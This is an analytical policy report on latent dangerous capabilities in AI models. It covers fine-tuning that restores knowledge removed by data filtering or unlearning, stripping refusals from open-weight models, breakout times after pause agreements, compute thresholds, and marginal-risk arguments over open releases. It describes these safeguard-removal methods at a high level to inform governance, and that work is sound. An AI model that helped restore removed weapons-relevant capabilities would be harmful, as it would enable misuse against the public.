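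The 7,000 figure measures how little the model knew rather than how long it would take to teach. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a leading unlearning method. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams studied different subjects, used models of different sizes and compared filtering with different defences, so it's hard to say which figure would hold for a large modern model.

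Many developers would rather keep a capability for trusted customers than lose it altogether. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and directs most of the learning about that subject into that module. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the full model in-house. Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and better when only half of the data was labeled, which is closer to what a real developer would face.

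The result's durability is mostly unknown. Roland and colleagues tested it with an attack of about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the budget in *Deep Ignorance*. That attack reversed most of the unlearning they tested for comparison, but they expect a larger one to partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

### Biological design models

Some AI models learn from protein or genetic sequences, and biologists use them to predict and design biological molecules. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for many laboratories to retrain. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of training as a precaution. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded kind of data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. The team couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back because it had no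 unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, solved that problem by training matching pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worked at first. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but filtered models improved only 36% as much with size. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins.

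Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data, and nearly all the lost performance returned. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single chip and cost less than $80. The data was already public, so an attacker would not face the bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for. (The tests measured predictions about proteins, and no accepted method converts those scores into a risk of harm.)

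Restoring performance took three to six times the resources at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think this requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it would be growing from a very low base. Greater size may also not help developers in general. The fine-tuning data needed grew as a share of the original training in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, but shrank in the language models that Rathi and Radford tested.

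More promisingly, the models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family, and learned little about it from other families. Controlling access to the most sensitive data might therefore protect more than filtering does. But the controls would have to start before the data becomes public, and much of it is already public.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as toxic language. Hacking fits neither description well. Some of it is specialist knowledge about particular tools and known flaws, which a filter could remove. But much of it is reading code, noticing mistakes, testing ideas and persisting when they fail, and companies train their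 programming models to do these things. When GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into attacks, it had to work out what each fix had changed, which an assistant helping Firefox's own programmers must also be able to do.

Two of the results above seem to contradict this, but neither experiment tested hacking. TAR suppressed cybersecurity knowledge with less loss of general ability than biology knowledge, but Tamirisa and colleagues tested for that knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Their measure of general ability also left out the school and university subjects closest to cybersecurity, so it could have missed damage to computing skills. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from the rest of a model, but their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they tested how well the model predicted the text of other such papers. They warn that clean separation may be impossible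 where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

A developer could probably remove writing about hacking from a model's training data and still produce a model that programs well and could look up what was removed. This is an inference, since none of these teams filtered the training data of a capable programming model and then had it attack real software. But it is a good reason not to assume that filtering's success in biology will carry over to hacking. Thinking Machines Lab publishes open-weight models itself, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes data curation, even for specialised knowledge, as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

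### What a developer can claim

If a tester restores a capability for $80, the true cost is at most $80. Later methods can only lower that estimate, just as they can only raise a release-day estimate of capability.

A developer can still make a useful claim, for example that a skilled team with $10,000 of computing power and no specialist data spent three weeks trying to restore a named capability and failed. It might also have to concede that a team with a good dataset would need a day. Both statements specify an actor, a capability and a starting point, as an estimate of breakout time must. An unqualified statement that a model "cannot" help with weapons specifies none of these, and no experiment so far supports it.

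A filter that would delay a novice for years no longer does so once a better-equipped group restores the capability and posts the altered model for others to copy. A developer therefore most needs to measure how long the filter would delay the most capable group that might share its work.

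## How fast could an actor with large computing resources reach a capability it has renounced?

A state or company that renounces a capability usually keeps the chips, engineers and existing models it would need to build it. If the capability is only a little beyond today's best models, such an actor could probably reach it in less than a year, and sooner if it has kept buying chips since the promise. Nobody has observed an actor do this, so any estimate has to rely on trends in the inputs to AI development and on theoretical models.

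### What the actor can draw on

The chips that answer users' questions can also train models. A company that promised to stop building more capable models could use all its chips to serve customers and switch them back to training later, without putting up new buildings that outsiders could see. The time this saves depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) imagines a laboratory that at full speed spends half of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. He assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. If so, moving the customers' 45% to capability research would raise its pace by about 38%, since √(0.95 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1.38, and would cut a 12-month project to a little under nine months.

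A state may be able to draw on far more computing power than its leading AI laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

An actor that has to build a data centre before it can start training is slower than one with chips already installed. According to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest data centre for frontier AI so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12.

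Better algorithms reduce the number of chips an actor needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the true figure could be quite different. When Ho and colleagues compared individual models, they found yearly reductions of anywhere from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, though they call that method unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. An actor that has stopped its own research still gains from this progress, because much of it spreads through papers, published code and newly hired staff.

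Progress may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training but before any reinforcement learning. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figure may reflect progress in programming more than general progress.

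Distillation helps an actor that is behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about half. The evidence for that reduction is thin. ChinaTalk adds that followers save money in other ways, such as by buying specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

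Distillation needs a stronger model that the actor can query, so it does little for a leader that breaks its own promise. Suppliers of such models can also make distillation harder. Anthropic has said that early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

An actor that starts from strong weights skips most of the expensive general training, and further training can make the model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than either but scored only 137, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Equal loss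 doesn't prove that two models share the same weights, and few organisations can do reinforcement learning as well as OpenAI. But those that can may be able to make a good base model much more capable.

Existing models also help to build their successors. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means it could complete most of a task from brief instructions, under human supervision. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI help was the most likely explanation. The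 speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks. Still, a company that freezes its models at their present level could use them as research assistants from the first day of a breakout.

### Limits stated in computing power

Some laws and proposed agreements identify dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need 100 days to perform that many operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, about 4,800 chips could reach the same capability in the same time a year later, and about 800 the year after that. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models every year. Finke likewise argues that a cap on training compute would not pause development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements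 About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors also have to watch ever smaller clusters.

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But algorithmic progress would offset that tenfold cut in about 15 months at a sixfold gain per year, or about 25 months at a threefold gain.

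People disagree about how much this damages plans for a verified pause. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in models trained with that much compute, a limit could still catch them for a while. Nesov's figures are guesses, and Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model. His reply is a reason to keep measuring compute, but it gives no reason to think a fixed limit will keep working.

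### How long a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped

Gan's paper is the clearest attempt so far to turn these inputs into a breakout time. It describes two countries, a leader and a follower. The leader halts at some level of capability while the follower carries on. The follower makes progress in two ways: through its own research, which adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap is left. If the gap is G, the follower closes it at this speed:

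monthly progress = a + δG

Gan takes a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. In the simplest version of his model, where the follower's own research never speeds up, those two numbers determine its pace throughout. If the initial gap is 100 units, the follower's own research closes about 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes about 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at about 16.7 units a month, a pace that would close the whole gap in six months. Halfway there, diffusion provides only 6.6 units a month and the total has dropped to 10. Near the end there is almost nothing left to copy, and the pace falls to 3.4. The first half of the gap takes 3.8 months and the second half takes 8.2.

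That is why catching up takes longer than the raw lead. The general formula is:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at that moment. Here u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies roughly 80% of the follower's initial speed. The more a follower depends on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch a leader that has stopped, relative to the leader's raw lead. With no diffusion, the follower would need exactly the six months.

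### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Now suppose that both countries pause and comply. Neither builds a more capable model, so the visible gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Because quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, the pace at which the follower could do research doubles every year.

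If the follower cheats after one year, it has twice the research capacity it had at the start. In the formula, *a* doubles and u halves, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. If it cheats after two years, *a* has quadrupled and the catch-up time is about 5.1 months. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. These figures differ because the full model also lets compute grow during the catch-up and lets better models speed up research.

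The decline is steeper for followers that rely less on copying. This table gives Gan's results for followers that all start six months behind.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion (main case) | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.61 months | 2.60 months |
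| No diffusion, about half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months |
| No diffusion, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |

A leader that breaks its own promise has nobody ahead to copy, so its time depends on its own research alone. Take a capability that it would have reached after 12 months at full speed had it never paused. Gan's equations imply that after a year of pause it would need 7.0 months, and after two years 3.9. (The first figure is more than six months, even though research capacity has doubled, because a shorter project gains less from the chips that arrive while it is under way.)

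Someone watching only the two countries' published capabilities would see no change over two years. In that time, the response window would shrink by more than six months in the main case, assuming the response takes as long as before. Gan then asks when the two countries could still afford enough monitoring to deter cheating.

### What an open release changes

Gan doesn't model an open-weight release, but his constant-speed formula gives a rough idea of what one would do. The following numbers are an illustration and do not appear in his paper. Suppose the follower is six months behind, the leader has halted, and somebody publishes a model halfway between them. This is roughly the position of a country six months behind the best public models that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 93 days behind. The gap halves, so u falls from about 3.9 to just under 2:

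T* = ln(1 + 1.96) / 0.133 ≈ 8.2 months

The release removes half of the gap but only a third of the catch-up time, because the follower would have covered that half faster than the other. In the formula, the release has the same effect as a year of growth in computing power, since doubling *a* and halving G₀ both cut u by half. With both the release and a year of growth, the time falls to about 5.1 months. These figures may be too high because they leave out any help the published model gives the follower's researchers.

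Policies that slow diffusion have the opposite effect. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial 12, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Better security at the leading laboratories might halve the rate of diffusion, but it would achieve much less if another developer kept publishing weights of similar quality.

Published weights also limit how far anyone can turn the clock back. One way to lengthen breakout times would be for companies to destroy their most capable closed models, so that a cheater had to start from further behind. But nobody with the chips to use it has to start from anything worse than the best open model:

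lowest possible starting point = best open model

Open-weight models give every actor a minimum starting point, which puts an upper limit on breakout time. Destroying every closed model would therefore set the leading companies back only by about the current lag of open models (three months on general ability and six to seven on hacking), plus whatever lead their unreleased models give them. ChinaTalk guesses that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead. The companies would probably catch up faster the second time, because their staff would remember how they did it and they would have more chips. Each better open release improves the minimum starting point, and a later agreement can't reverse that.

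### How far to trust these numbers

Gan describes his calibration as illustrative. He takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and sets the rate of diffusion to make those two figures consistent. Nobody has directly measured the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion, and his estimate of it is sensitive to both figures. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of that progress when the lead is four months and 58% when it is eight.

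The assumption that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is easier to check. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing at that rate and OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. But these companies are spending during a race, and growth could slow under a pause on new models, which might discourage investors, or if the agreement limited chips as well as training. If the stock of chips stopped growing, most of the decline in Gan's catch-up times would disappear, although algorithms that leaked or came from countries outside the agreement could still shorten them.

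The catch-up time covers only how long the follower takes to match a leader that has stopped advancing. If the renounced capability lies beyond the leader's level, the follower has to develop the remainder without anyone to copy. In Gan's calibration, its own research then moves at about 13% of the leader's full speed, so catching up could take a year and the remaining progress much longer.

A more basic objection is that data, talent and engineering set the pace, rather than chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and judges that three are getting little for their money. Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model, which the article attributes to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders. IFP's estimate that 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months also supports this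 objection, since it makes each doubling worth only about three months. METR also found that Anthropic was speeding up for reasons other than more training compute.

The objection is strong against estimates of breakout time based only on a count of chips. A state whose hardware is held by cloud companies and that has no experienced team could take far longer than Gan's follower. But developers also need compute to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, and ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho for the view that there is little reason to expect laboratories short of compute to find such improvements faster than those with plenty. Catching up also takes less talent than leading, since the follower already knows that the capability can be achieved and often roughly how. The objection is weakest against the leading companies and the governments that could direct them, because they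 have the data and the engineers as well as the chips.

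## Should a capability that is only within reach count as a risk in itself?

A capability within reach should count as a risk because it makes harm more likely, but an assessor should count that harm only once. Some people count only demonstrated capabilities. Others consider latent capability a harm in itself because it leaves less time to respond and changes how people behave, even if nobody ever acquires the capability.

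### Counting only what someone has demonstrated

The best reason for ignoring latent capability is that it is so common. Many university biology departments could make something terrible if they tried, but almost none will. A rule that restricts people for what they might do has no obvious limit, and a developer can hardly prove that nobody will turn its model into a weapon. The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" over the assumption that closed models are safer.

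The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) took a similar line two years earlier, advising the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the models then available. Yet the study's *Background* chapter concedes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some models later, but this works only for models not yet published.

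The word "demonstrated" is also unclear. Suppose a tester strips a model's refusals, trains it on specialist data and gets it to do something dangerous. The tester has demonstrated the capability, although no criminal has it. If tests like this count, the two sides have little left to disagree about, since a worst-case fine-tuning test is a way of measuring latent capability. If they don't count, regulators have to wait for someone to misuse the model.

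A latent capability may soon become an actual one. NTIA's *Public Safety* quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, a DNA model released in 2024. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave a dangerous capability out of an open model is "far from final".

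### Latent capability as part of the probability of harm

A simple formula shows where latent capability belongs:

expected harm = p × s × H

Here p is the chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds before others stop it, and H is the damage if it succeeds. Latent capability mainly raises s, because a shorter breakout time leaves others less time to respond. It can also raise p, because an easier attack may tempt more people. It therefore matters most where breakout is faster than detection and response together, and where someone has a motive to attack. If nobody would ever try, p is zero and a short breakout time does no damage through this route.

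It follows that the same release can matter a great deal in one field and little in another. If detecting and answering an attempt takes six months, cutting the breakout time from ten years to five changes little, because others have plenty of time either way. Cutting it from a year to a month changes a lot. Cutting it further, from a month to a week, again changes little, because the response was already too slow. (In practice nobody knows these times exactly, so the change is gradual.)

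In biology, the response may almost always be too slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that capable models could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the response would come too late whether breakout took one month or six. A release would then do harm mostly by increasing the number of people able to attempt such an attack.

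Assessors can easily count the same harm twice here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a criminal group attempts a certain attack this year, and a successful attack would cost $1 billion. The group needs a year to prepare, which gives the police time to stop 80% of attempts. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $20 million. If a newly released model cuts the preparation to a month, and the police can then stop only 10% of attempts, the expected harm rises to $90 million. The release therefore adds $70 million.

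Lost response time causes losses only because more attacks succeed. If an assessor's $90 million estimate for misuse already includes those attacks, adding a separate $70 million for "lost response time" counts them twice, and the $160 million total is too high.

### Costs that arise even if nobody tries

An assessor can check for this mistake by asking whether the loss would still occur if nobody ever attempted the attack. Even without an attempt, companies may buy extra defences, a government may start its own weapons programme as a hedge against a rival's, and negotiators may give up on an agreement they no longer trust. Nuclear latency can have such effects between states. People who call latent capability a harm of its own are right about these losses, which belong in a separate entry. Lost response time should not get its own entry, because it matters only if someone attempts the attack.

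Even if defence spending is listed separately from misuse, the total can be overstated. Suppose that after the release, companies spend $15 million on defences, which raise the share of attacks stopped from 10% to 30%. Expected losses from misuse fall from $90 million (0.1 × 0.9 × $1 billion) to $70 million (0.1 × 0.7 × $1 billion), so the total cost is $85 million. Adding the $15 million to the original $90 million would count losses that the spending prevented.

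*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) follows a similar rule in a mathematical model of release decisions. Because nobody can recall published weights, the model adds a one-time penalty for releasing them. This penalty covers only lasting losses that the rest of the model leaves out, and the model counts ordinary misuse separately.

### The marginal-risk objection

Even if latent capability counts, a particular release may add none. The idea of judging open models by their marginal risk comes mainly from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor following their method would:

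1. specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have
2. establish how large the risk is without open models
3. establish what defences already exist
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied this to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an image model on a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

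The method has held up better than the finding about software. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users successfully automating the search for flaws with an open model, and they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show how much open models have improved since then. The team had said the assessment should change as models improved. They also warned that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

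NTIA made the test stricter by counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition protects a developer whose model only matches one that people can already download. But NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish an unsafe open model.

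### When a substitute is not really a substitute

The marginal-risk objection works only if dangerous people can and would use the alternative. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined AI companies' safety policies. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

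Williams and colleagues argue that this leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The company must also judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards correctly, although it often struggles to measure its own.

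The same conditions apply to open weights. Kimi K3 is a poor substitute when the user lacks the hardware to run it. If another developer published a model that had the same scores but fitted on a single server, a comparison of scores would show no marginal risk, yet many more people could use the capability.

### Small increases that add up

Each release can also become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and ten successive releases each raise that chance by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully report a 10% increase over what was already available. After the tenth release the yearly chance is about 2.6% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), but no single report shows the total increase.

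*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers often don't make clear whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the accumulated rise in risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against earlier ones. A baseline that includes models competitors are expected to release is even worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a company using one may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

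OpenAI judged that gpt-oss added little to existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a moving target and object that no outsider oversaw the judgment. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Tse and colleagues would apply more scrutiny the closer an open model comes to the best closed ones. Under that rule, an open model would qualify for lighter checks as closed models improved, even though it was no less dangerous.

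*Marginal risk is BS*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues against the whole idea of marginal risk. It gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and points out that a second careless laboratory nearby would not excuse the first. That is true, but the comparison fits accidents better than misuse. A second careless laboratory nearly doubles the danger, while a second, equally good set of instructions does not, because an attacker needs only one.

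A reader replied with an example about AI that escapes human control. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The overall chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With only two developers it is 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author accepted that the original argument was too simple, but noted that when risks are small, the combined risk is closer to their sum. The example also shows why marginal risk is a limited guide to policy, since every developer after the first could say that it adds fairly little even though the total risk is intolerable.

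A developer deciding alone has good reason to ask how much risk its own release adds. A government also has to ask whether the total risk from all releases is acceptable. If each release adds little but the total is too high, the remedy has to cover all developers, because restraint by one would achieve almost nothing.

### Who gains most from a release

Commey works out how the effect of a release differs between groups. An actor who can't use the model will look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each actor finds an adequate one at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of still having none after t years is then e^(−λt). An open release gives the actor the capability at once, so it makes a difference only in those cases where the actor would still have been without it:

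gain from release after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Here, q is how useful the capability is to that actor. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have a rate close to zero. The table shows the results as a share of the capability's full value to each group.

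| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Gain after three months | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 79% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | very long | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

This lends some support to the case for openness. If a capability is equally useful to attackers and defenders, withholding it hinders defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. But opportunists gain the most from open release, so the strength of the case depends largely on how many there are and how much damage they could do.

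The order of the first two rows depends on the values chosen. Commey's main calculation gives adversaries a slightly higher q than defenders (1.10 against 0.95), and the gains after a year are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.47. Two of Commey's other examples reverse the order. In one, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, and after a year the release has added 82% of the full value for adversaries and 22% for defenders. In the other, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more than defenders do, because the capability is five times as useful to them.

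The formula also assumes that people can use an open model immediately, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group finds one independently of the others. Independence is the hardest of these to accept, because when another developer publishes a comparable model, all three groups can get it on the same day, including the opportunists. If such a model typically took six months to appear, the opportunists' rate of finding a substitute would be about 2 a year rather than zero, and the original release would add only about 14% for them after one year (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). A developer may therefore achieve little by withholding a model alone, even if all developers might achieve a lot by doing so together.

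Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them. Giving selected defenders a head start before publishing is best in 31%. Keeping the model under the company's control is best in 18%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping control is best in 32% of cases, and with narrower ones in only 8%.

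The results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Keeping control is best in only 2.5% of cases when harm from opportunists is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38% when that harm is in the highest quarter. Safeguards can therefore be worth having even if a skilled attacker can remove them, because they may stop a casual one, at least until someone posts a copy without them.

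Commey also gives a formula for whether a head start works. Selected defenders have to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, λ is the adversaries' rate, and T is the length of the head start. With Commey's main figures of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and adversaries fast (4), it works 11% of the time, and even an endless head start would barely improve on that. The defenders' speed can matter much more than the length of the head start.

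### The case for openness

The July letter responded to the release of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first companies to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, who acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban.

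One of their main arguments is that open models help defenders, because many teams are likely to find more flaws than one company can. The best example is still the Hugging Face break-in. After closed models refused to help, the investigators used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, which also kept the evidence inside the company. But Commey points out that defenders could prepare for such refusals in other ways, such as a vetted private copy of an unpublished model or an emergency mode for identified investigators.

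The argument from research is stronger. Outside scientists need weights to study how a model works internally, and they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model that the company has retired. Kapoor and colleagues note that safety filters can also block legitimate work on harmful behaviour. Some questions, however, require the training data as well as the weights, and developers rarely publish it. Much of what is known about latent capability comes from open models. The outside teams that stripped refusals from Llama or attacked its safeguards needed the weights to do it.

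Openness can also spread power more widely. The signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave critical technology in a few hands. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights can increase competition, but doubt that they do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. A release that narrows the gap between the strong and the weak still increases the total amount of dangerous capability, so distributing power more fairly doesn't necessarily make people safer.

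Amodei did not sign. In his reply he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His view of biology gives some reason to agree with him in that field. The companies have a better case in software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it.

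Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Commey notes that a company selling access to a closed model profits from restrictions whether or not they improve security. A company that publishes weights can gain customers or undercut a rival while other people suffer the harm from misuse. These interests are a reason to prefer measurements to statements of principle, though they don't refute either side's arguments.

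### An estimate in lives

Some people accept that open models could cause many deaths and still think that publishing them might be right. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered open models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons. He guessed that such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if there were only well-guarded closed models. This is an average over many possible futures, since in most years nothing would happen, but the chance of a pandemic would be slightly higher.

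Greenblatt reached the figure by taking about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and assuming open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about a third of a point, or a deadlier disease. He says the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 imply about 2.4 million expected deaths a year at today's population, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4%. The reader couldn't say whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates, based on surveys of experts, that were not yet public.

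He still thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths. His main worry is that very powerful AI will take control from humans, which he considers about 30% likely. Open models could reduce that danger by letting outside researchers work on safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He did not campaign for such releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he also advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them.

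The argument depends on a very small effect on a very large number. Greenblatt puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people. If open models reduced that figure by one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of deaths from misuse. If they increased it by the same amount, they would add as many deaths as misuse causes in a year. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models might increase the danger by helping more people to advance AI. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the estimate of the benefit is much rougher than the already rough estimate of deaths from misuse.

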